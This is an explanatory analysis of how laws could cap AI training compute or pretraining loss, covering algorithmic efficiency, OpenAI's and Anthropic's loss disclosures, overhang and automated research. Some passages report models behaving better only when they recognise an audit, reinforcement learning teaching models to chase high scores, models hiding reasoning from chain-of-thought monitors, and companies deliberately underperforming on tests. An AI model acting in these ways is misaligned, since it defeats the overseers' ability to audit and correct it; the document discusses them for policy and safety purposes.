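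Further training is riskier. If the company trained the old model with another 10^26 FLOP using the new methods, that would be equivalent to roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP with the original methods. The total would be about 1.5 × 10^27, well above the first cap. Aguirre's rules for counting compute would prevent this, and would also stop the company from distilling the old model into a new one, because in both cases the count would start above the new cap. But read strictly, the rules would forbid even a small update to fix a safety problem.

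A small allowance for updates, such as the MIRI draft's 10^23 FLOP for post-training existing models, would be more practical. The allowance would also have to fall over time, because better post-training methods would improve models more with the same compute.

The case for keeping and running old models is weaker if the government cut the cap because a test had revealed a danger. Anthropic's 2025 policy sets out steps for a model that needs protections the company doesn't yet have. The company would first try temporary measures, such as blocking some responses or storing the model's parameters on an isolated network. If those weren't enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one and, if it still couldn't secure the parameters, delete them. It would also pause training of equally capable models. A law could follow the same order, though companies would probably demand compensation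 for deleting something they had built legally, and nobody could recall a model whose parameters were already public.

If companies could keep their old models, established companies might also support a cap lower than safety required. If the government cut the cap too far, newcomers could no longer match the models that established companies already had.

### Predictability and repeated cuts

Developers plan data centres and training runs well in advance, so an unpredictable cap is costly. If next year's rate could be anything from 3x to 20x, a company facing a cap of 10^27 FLOP wouldn't know whether to plan a run of 3.3 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It could use spare chips to serve customers, but it might waste months preparing a run that became illegal. A law could limit the agency to rates between, say, 3x and 10x, so that next year's cap would be between 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

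The law would also have to deal with training runs already in progress when the cap falls. The simplest rule is to apply the cap that was in force when training began, but companies might rush to start large runs before each cut. Regulators could require a finishing date and prevent developers from adding compute beyond the original plan. Small monthly cuts would also reduce the incentive to rush. If the cap fell sixfold a year, starting a month earlier would allow a company only about 16% more compute.

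Repeated cuts are politically difficult because the companies that have to cancel planned training runs know exactly what they lose, while the benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never have happened anyway. If the cap is working, there may be no dangerous models, which opponents can present as evidence that the current limit is low enough. An agency that has to win this argument every year will probably lose it eventually.

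The default therefore matters when officials can't agree. A cap that changes only through periodic review would stay where it is, while one that the law lowers every month would keep falling. An agency could still correct the rate once a year, and a capability test result could trigger an immediate cut if progress jumped. Opponents would have to win a vote in the legislature to repeal the schedule, whereas under periodic review they only have to block a vote to lower the cap.

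## Could a limit on prediction error replace a limit on compute?

Lawmakers could avoid having to estimate algorithmic efficiency by limiting how well a model predicts text, instead of how much compute is used to train it. Pretraining loss, which measures prediction error, falls when a developer uses more compute or uses it more efficiently. If the law forbade any loss below a certain level, and pretraining efficiency improved by a factor of *g* each year, the compute needed to reach that level would fall from *C* to *C* / *g^t* after *t* years. A compute cap would have to be lowered by the same factor, but a loss limit would have this effect without anyone having to know whether *g* was 3x or 20x.

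The AI company Magic reports a large gap of this kind in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*. On a set of unseen mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model had a loss of 0.678 bits per byte of text. A model that Magic trained with about 10^23 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of V4-Pro's compute, reached 0.647. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid V4-Pro but could allow Magic's better model, while a loss limit of 0.7 would forbid both. Magic chose the problems, so they may suit its training data, but even a much smaller gap would make a compute cap ineffective.

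### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on November 22, 2026 that AI companies use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also lists the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Companies usually keep these figures secret, and Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

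OpenAI measured the loss as log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its internal source code that the models hadn't seen in training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the measure depends on the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

**log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)**

According to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. If the scores use natural logarithms, 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.732 means 48%.

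Pachocki argues that benchmarks quickly become too easy, while loss has been a consistent measure for years and has reliably signalled new capabilities. Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, they began solving long-standing mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects further field-changing capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which ones and thinks nobody may be testing for them. A similar burst of progress in AI research could come as early as 2027.

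Under the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone, and then the next limit would apply. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

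This example helps explain why Pachocki would limit pretraining in particular. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Developers then have less to monitor. A limit on loss would restrict this hidden ability more directly than a limit on overall capability, much of which comes from reasoning that developers can still read.

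Pachocki admits four weaknesses in the measure. Losses measured on different data aren't comparable, and a model's loss doesn't indicate which particular tasks it can do. The measure also doesn't capture the gains from reasoning, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. The last problem makes it hard to choose a limit. Lowering the loss on OpenAI's code from 0.732 to 0.70 would remove about a quarter of the remaining avoidable error if the lowest possible loss were 0.6, but only 7% if it were 0.3.

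### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the 13 released models in OpenAI's data. Its paper, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines to the models' losses, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of roughly four to ten times.

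The difference affects how soon a limit would take effect. Starting from the unreleased November model, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate and 0.68 in four months. At the old rate, reaching those losses would take about 17 and 28 months.

It is less clear whether the new rate will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that several delayed improvements may have arrived together. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. In gw's view, once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply that research and use the extra compute it had accumulated. gw considers this the default explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out.

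*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects instead that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the newer tokenizer cuts code into longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress between those models. But the tokenizer change came long before February 2026, so it can't explain the break by itself.

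Another puzzle is that broad measures of capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation that METR researchers suggested on December 5. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss hardly changes. If OpenAI made most of its progress this way before 2026 and more of it through pretraining afterwards, the scores could rise steadily while the loss suddenly fell faster. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its usual research.

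Anthropic's data make the catch-up explanation more plausible. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell about twice as fast, to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. METR also sees a speed-up at Anthropic in 2026, but it is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before then while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

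OpenAI's chart shows when each model came out but not how much compute was used to train it, so researchers can't use the chart to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. To compare companies, they would also need the models' losses on the same text.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's losses on December 4 and argued against relying on a loss limit. He agrees that loss is a better guide to capability than total training compute. A developer with no internal limits on the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to a loss limit.

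One problem is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. The figures in the table are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
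| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

The three Sonnet models also show how fast a fixed loss limit could weaken. Their score rose by 10.5 points in eight months with almost no change in loss. That is about three quarters of Anthropic's average pace between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, so a loss limit at that level would have slowed progress only a little.

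However, the first large gains from reinforcement learning may have been unusual. Loss and capability moved together more closely in 2026. Between Fable 5 in June and the unreleased November model, the loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and their capability score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. There were still exceptions, such as an unreleased August model that had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower.

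Kaplan also objects that developers could make the loss look worse without making the finished model worse. They could change how training winds down, add goals other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text differ from the training data. This would do their business little harm, because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. To lower its score on a capability index, however, a company would have to make its product worse or cheat deliberately, which auditors would be more likely to notice.

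That contrast is weaker for models a company uses only internally, since there are no customers to disappoint. Those are also the models most likely to speed up AI research. A company could train such a model to do badly on the index while its own researchers used its full abilities.

Kaplan also argues that a loss limit could make AI development more dangerous by pushing companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks that reward a model for succeeding. If even one rewards the wrong behaviour, heavy training can teach the model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its developers intended. Companies might also evade the limit by moving ordinary next-token prediction from pretraining into the later reinforcement-learning stage.

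As evidence that stronger pretraining can help with safety, Kaplan compares four models that went through post-training at about the same time. The models with larger, stronger pretraining behaved better in an automated audit, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and four models from one company aren't enough to show that limiting pretraining would be harmful overall.

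OpenAI's concern about hidden reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. Kaplan accepts that models can do more without visible reasoning as loss falls, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. Kaplan replies that AI monitors will also improve with better pretraining. That may be true, but a better monitor still can't read reasoning that a model never writes down.

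In place of a single loss limit, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things:

- capability after post-training, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index
- whether models can evade safety monitors
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved

Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and check these measures, including on unreleased models. Kaplan also supports a delay between finishing a powerful new model and using it for AI research. This would cover much more of the risk than a loss limit, but each measure would need its own test and threshold. Regulators would then face the problems with capability tests that a loss limit was supposed to avoid.

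### Would an incomplete limit still help?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports a loss limit despite similar objections. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which companies agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as some other ways to slow AI development.

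They agree that the limit would be incomplete. Existing pretrained models may be strong enough that post-training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even smarter systems without crossing the limit. So they think any lasting slowdown would have to cover more than pretraining. They would add further limits rather than reject this one, unless having this limit made companies less willing to accept the others.

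Kaplan's argument is harder to answer this way, because it concerns what companies would do in response to the limit. If they replaced pretraining with more dangerous reinforcement learning, a partial limit could be worse than none. How much they would do so is unknown, but they already have strong commercial reasons to do as much useful reinforcement learning as they can, so the limit might not change their behaviour much. Limiting post-training at the same time would reduce the risk further.

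Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, since companies could keep finding better algorithms that they weren't yet allowed to use. They would strongly prefer a version that also limited research on pretraining algorithms.

To show how easily a developer could manipulate the loss, they imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter "Z". If the model gives that letter a probability of zero, its log-perplexity is infinite on any test containing the letter. An auditor would catch this immediately, but a developer could make a less obvious change, such as altering the model's outputs so that every correct token got 10% less probability. The log-perplexity would rise by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, which is equal to eight months of OpenAI's recent progress. The model could still rank the tokens in the same order and be just as useful.

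Auditors would therefore have to do more than run a test. Larsen and colleagues propose that they read the training code and check the data for signs of manipulation. Auditors might also train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden, which would quickly undo a trick like the 10% reduction.

Some cases would be harder to judge. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in missing words, and either could worsen the model's score on ordinary next-token prediction. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and the standard to improve over time. Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify who would judge compliance.

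### How loss compares with FLOP as a legal limit

A law needs a quantity that companies can plan around and outsiders can check. Prediction error is better than compute in some of these respects and worse in others.

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows it | Before training, from the planned model and data | During pretraining, with only a forecast beforehand |
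| What an inspector needs | Reliable records of the training run | The pretrained model and suitable test text |
| Comparison between companies | Possible with common counting rules | Possible only with the same text and a common unit |
| Main way to cheat | Hide some of the compute | Make predictions look worse |
| Effect of better pretraining methods | The limit weakens | The limit keeps its meaning |
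| Effect of better post-training methods | The limit weakens | The limit weakens |

Under a loss limit, a company couldn't be certain that a training run would be legal before starting it. It would have to predict the final loss from smaller runs and stop training if the loss fell too far. The company could still check compliance earlier than with a capability test on a finished model, because it can measure loss before reinforcement learning. The law would have to specify exactly when to measure loss, since changing the last steps of pretraining can change it.

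Checking a loss takes little compute once an inspector has the model. Running V4-Pro on a billion tokens of test text would take about 2 × 49 billion × 1 billion, or 10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 could do in about half a week at full speed. Checking a claim about effective compute could take far more. The inspector would still need to know that the company had handed over the right model and hadn't trained another in secret.

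Measuring loss per byte, as Magic does, makes models with different tokenizers comparable. Suppose two models have a loss of 0.2 per byte on the same text, but one uses tokens that average four bytes and the other five. Their losses per token would be 0.8 and 1.0, even though they predict the text equally well. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a test set for all the leading companies.

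The choice of text would matter more. OpenAI's internal code is convenient because other companies are unlikely to have trained on it, but a model could be poor at predicting code and still be dangerous in biology. If the law used only code, a developer could leave some code out of pretraining to keep the model's error above the limit, then teach it to program. A broad test set would make this harder, and keeping it secret would stop companies from adjusting their models to it.

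Companies may also resist disclosure. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). A loss limit could avoid much of this conflict, because an inspector would only have to announce whether a model had passed, not its loss or how the company achieved it.

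A law could use both compute and loss. Companies would notify inspectors before any training run above a low compute threshold, and inspectors would measure each model's loss before post-training could begin. The law could also cap the compute used for reinforcement learning, to cover capability gains that loss doesn't measure. That cap would have to keep falling as reinforcement learning became more efficient.

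## Would a cap on training also slow the algorithms?

All the estimates of the efficiency multiplier come from years in which the largest training runs kept growing. A cap would stop that growth, and algorithmic progress might slow too. If the multiplier stayed at 6x a year, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10^24 after three years to hold models to the same level of capability. If the multiplier dropped to 2x, the cap would only have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^26.

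There are two reasons to expect a slowdown. Some improvements save more compute in larger runs, so developers gain less from them if runs stop growing. Researchers also need compute to discover and test improvements, and a cap could leave them with too little.

### Most past gains depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the operation each artificial neuron applies to its input, cut compute by a factor of 1.17. A better way of encoding the order of the tokens cut it by a factor of 1.44,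 and the largest single saving was a factor of just under 2.

Even these figures overstate what the changes achieved together. Multiplying the separate savings from four of them gives a factor of 3.4, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the model needed only 1.3 times as much compute. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than an actual Model T because its other parts were designed for a different engine.

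At this small scale, about 10^15 FLOP, all the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the type of network commonly used for language before the transformer. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, brings the total to 76 times. That still leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

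The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training runs in 2023, they estimate that switching from an LSTM to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, the 2022 discovery that developers should train smaller models on more text, gave a further 3.7x reduction, which also grows with compute. Improvements that work equally well at any scale added only 2.6x.

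Together these multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of the total.

Scale dependence also makes the measured rate depend on the baseline algorithm. Suppose developers keep using the same mixture-of-experts method in larger and larger runs. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM. It doesn't improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer, because the researchers assume that mixture-of-experts saves 2x compute at every scale. Larger runs of an existing method can therefore produce a high measured rate, even if nobody finds a better method.

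### What a cap would take away

Let *f*(*C*) be the saving from a new method, so that it needs only *C* / *f*(*C*) operations to match the old method at *C*. Suppose the avoidable part of the prediction error falls in proportion to *C*^−*a* with the old method and *C*^−*b* with the new one, where *b* is larger. Then:

**f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − a/b)**

The saving therefore grows with compute. Epoch AI describes an earlier version of the LSTM experiments in which the transformer saved 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, a roughly fourfold increase in the saving for thirty times the compute.

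*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which mixture-of-experts cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. If developers adopted it at 10^20 and then made their runs ten times larger every year, the saving would reach 4x after five years. Someone comparing their models with the old method would record an efficiency gain of about 1.3x a year, even if nobody had discovered anything new. If a cap had kept runs at 10^20 FLOP, the saving would have stayed at 1.1x.

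A cap doesn't reverse efficiency gains that developers have already made at the permitted scale, and it doesn't stop further gains until their training runs reach the cap. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, so under a 10^27 cap Anthropic could still use at least ten times as much compute on such models. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 would have an immediate effect by forcing leading developers back to a scale where these methods save less compute.

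Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of the experiments to estimate how much slower algorithmic progress would have been without larger runs. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The annual efficiency gain would have been 1.9x instead of 3.3x. At the slower rate, a fixed cap would weaken by a factor of 7 over three years, instead of 35.

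Even 1.9x could be too high, because almost all of it comes from the one-time switch to the transformer. Forethought also cites studies in which the saving from mixture-of-experts grows with scale. It concludes that a hard cap on training would work better than people had assumed, which weakens the case for also restricting research.

That conclusion relies on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also put much less effort into finding the best way to train large LSTMs, and better settings could narrow the gap. The study ends in 2023 and includes no experiments on training data.

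More recent progress fits the explanation less well. In Epoch AI's review of the evidence, Ho points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. The Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used at most five times as much compute as GPT-4, far too little to explain how much more capable they are.

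Reinforcement learning might depend on scale too, because a small model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought thinks the gains probably grow with scale, but knows of no experiment that measures this.

The possible slowdown would help a cap meant to hold back the frontier more than one meant to keep a known capability out of reach. Frontier developers have been enlarging their training runs. The catch-up rates, however, come from models that used less and less compute, so growing runs can't have inflated them in the same way.

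### How much does scale distort recent estimates?

Davidson's article is about whether AI systems could improve AI software faster and faster without more chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. In many models of this, the outcome depends on a ratio, *r*:

**r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs**

If *r* is high enough, each improvement helps produce the next one sooner. Growing training runs inflate the numerator, which makes an explosion look more likely than it is. But Davidson thinks the error is small, because AI companies probably compare each model with methods from a few months or a year earlier, and runs don't grow much in that time. A comparison with the LSTMs of 2012 includes the effect of more than a decade of growth.

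Davidson illustrates this with another example that uses invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

| | Compute with 2026 methods | Compute with 2025 methods for the same performance | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual comparison | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3x |
| Run size held at the 2025 level | 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5x |

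A regulator should use the second row, because a cap also keeps the size of the largest runs constant. The difference is small in one year but compounds. After three years, a regulator using the usual comparison would cut the cap 37-fold, when a 16-fold cut would be enough. This error is smaller than the disagreement between published estimates of the multiplier. A regulator could avoid the error by requiring companies to test their new methods at the previous year's scale and report the result.

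Davidson's argument applies less well to the supply of research compute. In an intelligence explosion driven only by software, a company's total compute stays roughly constant, but under a cap on training runs, companies can keep buying chips and use them for more experiments.

### How much compute do researchers need?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends entirely on the compute available for experiments. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is experiment compute, then after a period of adjustment:

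**growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E**

Here λ measures how much more progress researchers get from extra compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If experiment compute grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency also grows half as fast. If experiment compute stops growing, researchers still make progress, but at a rate that falls towards zero.

A training cap doesn't limit *E*, because a company can run as many experiments as it likes, provided each one is below the cap. The cap might even increase *E*, since the company could spend on experiments what it would have spent on larger training runs. So in this model, a training cap wouldn't slow algorithmic progress. But the model assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so it leaves out the effect that Gundlach and colleagues found.

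Some experiments might still be too large to run under a cap. Barnett (2025) tested this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, using 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for every model trained in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware.

Many of the totals are small. All the experiments in the original transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips, which is about 1/25,000 of what the MIRI draft would allow for a single training run. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they performed the same calculations more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips,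 used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under different caps. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The simulated cap on operations is stricter than the caps in Aguirre's plan and the MIRI draft, because it adds together all the experiments behind an innovation, while those plans count each model separately.

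The requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute required grew about 2.5x a year, and hardware requirements roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the median innovation of this kind will take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s in 2028. At the same rate, the median wouldn't reach 10^27 FLOP until about 2035.

Barnett counted only what researchers reported in the papers, which leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scales. The larger tests can matter a lot. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. But a cap wouldn't prevent the tests that matter under it, because developers who can't train above the cap don't need to know whether a method works there.

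The study also covers only pretraining methods in openly documented models, and leading companies' secret methods may have taken much more compute to develop. It gives every innovation equal weight, so ruling out half of them could prevent far more or far less than half of the progress. But researchers under a cap would probably use compute more sparingly. They could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, so a cap might have ruled out fewer innovations than it did in the simulation.

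### Could a cap speed up the search for efficiency?

If companies can't improve their models with larger training runs, they have more reason to look for better algorithms. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 article by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives reasons to doubt that this would speed up algorithmic progress much. The people who scale up training can't necessarily switch to inventing algorithms, and algorithmic research wasn't held back by a lack of money. It is also unclear why companies hadn't already made faster progress on algorithms if they could easily have done so.

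These are good reasons to doubt that companies would find much more of the same kind of improvement, but a cap could also change what they look for. Leading developers now have limited use for methods that stop working as runs get larger, but under a cap a method would only have to work at the permitted size. Forethought cites research that found that filtering out poor training data helps when compute is limited but becomes harmful when there is enough compute. A lower cap would make more methods like this worth developing.

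DeepSeek has had to work with limited hardware, and according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, its algorithms reached frontier performance without frontier compute. This makes it plausible that a cap would lead companies to work harder on efficiency, but it doesn't show how much harder. DeepSeek could learn from companies that had more chips, but a global cap would limit those companies too. Leading companies also already have strong reasons to save compute, so a cap may add only modestly to their efforts.

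### When AI systems do the research

Automated research could raise the efficiency multiplier by much more. The model of algorithmic progress above assumes that only experiment compute matters. An appendix to the same paper adds research labour, *L*, with a weight of α between 0 and 1:

**growth rate of A = (λ / β) × [(1 − α) × growth rate of E + α × growth rate of L]**

Suppose compute and labour matter equally, so α is 0.5, and both double every year. If AI systems then make the supply of research labour grow eightfold a year, the term in brackets doubles, so algorithmic efficiency that had been improving 3x a year would eventually improve 9x a year. If α is close to zero because experiments are the bottleneck, the extra labour makes little difference.

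Tadepalli estimates how likely this process is to sustain itself when neither compute nor human labour grows. More capable AI systems can do a larger share of the research, and more efficient ones can do more research on the same chips. Both kinds of progress have to be fast enough, since neither can substitute for the other. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Capability is probably improving fast enough, but efficiency is borderline and is the largest source of uncertainty.

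A training cap is a weaker restriction than the one in these simulations, because companies could still buy more chips to run experiments and AI systems that do research. Ho expects compute shortages to limit the acceleration, because improvements that depend on scale need larger runs. But Ho also gives a roughly 15% chance that software would improve by about five orders of magnitude in a year once AI systems could do all the research.

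Recent forecasts suggest that limiting training achieves little if research continues. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the model behind the estimate probably understates the delay slightly.

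Keeping new models out of research for a while would do more. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) consider a rule that would bar companies from using a new model for AI research until 60 days after training it. They find that the rule would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is that short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

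A limit on research compute would have a larger effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, counting experiments as well as training. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

All three forecasts come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so they share assumptions and could be wrong in the same way. A six-week delay to one training run is also much milder than a permanent cap, which would keep limiting how capable the AIs that do research could be. But those AIs would still improve as algorithms did, and companies could run more copies of them as they bought more chips.

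### What happens when the limit ends?

A common objection to caps is that they create an overhang, so that AI would advance very quickly once the cap ended. AI Impacts explains that this would happen only if the cap ended suddenly or someone evaded it, and if developers could then catch up with where they would have been without it. A three-year cap would delay AI by three years if developers could only resume at the old pace, but the delay would vanish soon after the cap ended if they caught up completely. The actual delay would probably fall somewhere in between.

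The size of the overhang depends on whether the cap stays fixed. Under a fixed FLOP cap, developers can use each new algorithm straight away, so the overhang consists mainly of chips and money that they couldn't put into larger runs. If the government keeps lowering the cap to offset better algorithms, those efficiency gains add to the overhang as well.

A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 essay, calculated that a training run after a three-year pause could use about 32,000 times as much effective compute as one before it. The commenter assumed that computing would become 64 times cheaper during the pause, which looks much too high. At the 1.3x a year that Barnett cites, it would become only 2.2 times cheaper. If spending on the largest run also doubled each year, as the commenter assumed, physical compute would grow about 18-fold.

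The table applies that figure to both kinds of cap, assuming efficiency improves 6x a year. It converts effective compute into capability on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, where GPT-5 is about one point above GPT-4.

| Cap lifted after three years | Increase in effective compute | Jump in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 18x | 0.5 points |
| Cap lowered to offset better algorithms | 3,800x | 1.4 points |

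Lowering the cap is what keeps it meaningful, but it also makes the eventual jump almost three times as large.

These jumps depend on chip production, spending and research continuing as if there were no cap. The essay argues that they wouldn't, because a pause would reduce demand for all three. Several commenters reply that this applies to a pause on all AI research, but that a cap on the largest runs would leave most of the demand in place. That seems right, since companies would still want chips to serve customers and run experiments. Even so, catching up would take time. AI Impacts notes that a company would do better at a 10^28 FLOP run if it had done a 10^27 FLOP run the year before.

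Larsen and colleagues worry that someone could leak or steal the unused algorithms, or that a company could break the limit and return close to the original trend. They still think a limit can be worthwhile, because an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time the limit gained.

Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in 2029 without a cap, but six months after the cap ends if there is one until 2032. Governments and safety researchers would gain three and a half years, but they would have at most six months with models just below the dangerous level. AI Impacts thinks time is most valuable shortly before a dangerous capability arrives, so this would be a bad trade if the most useful safety research needs those models. But if AI systems were about to speed up research anyway, that last stage might have taken only six months without a cap, and little would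 be lost.

A government can avoid much of the jump by raising the cap in steps. If it allowed runs to grow threefold every six months, the 18-fold increase in compute would take more than a year, and inspectors could test the models at each step before allowing the next. This wouldn't help if a court struck down the cap or a new government repealed it overnight, which is why AI Impacts advises lawmakers to plan, when they introduce a cap, how it will end.

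## Can research that improves efficiency be restricted, and at what cost?

If a government lowers its cap every year to offset better algorithms, the cap will eventually fall to runs too small for inspectors to police. The time this takes depends on the efficiency multiplier, *g*:

**years of room = ln(starting cap / smallest run that inspectors can police) / ln(g)**

Suppose the cap starts at 10^27 FLOP and inspectors can police runs down to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. If efficiency improves 6x a year and the cap is lowered to match, it reaches 10^22 in 6.4 years. Learning to police runs ten times smaller would add only 1.3 years, while slowing algorithmic progress to 2x a year would add about ten.

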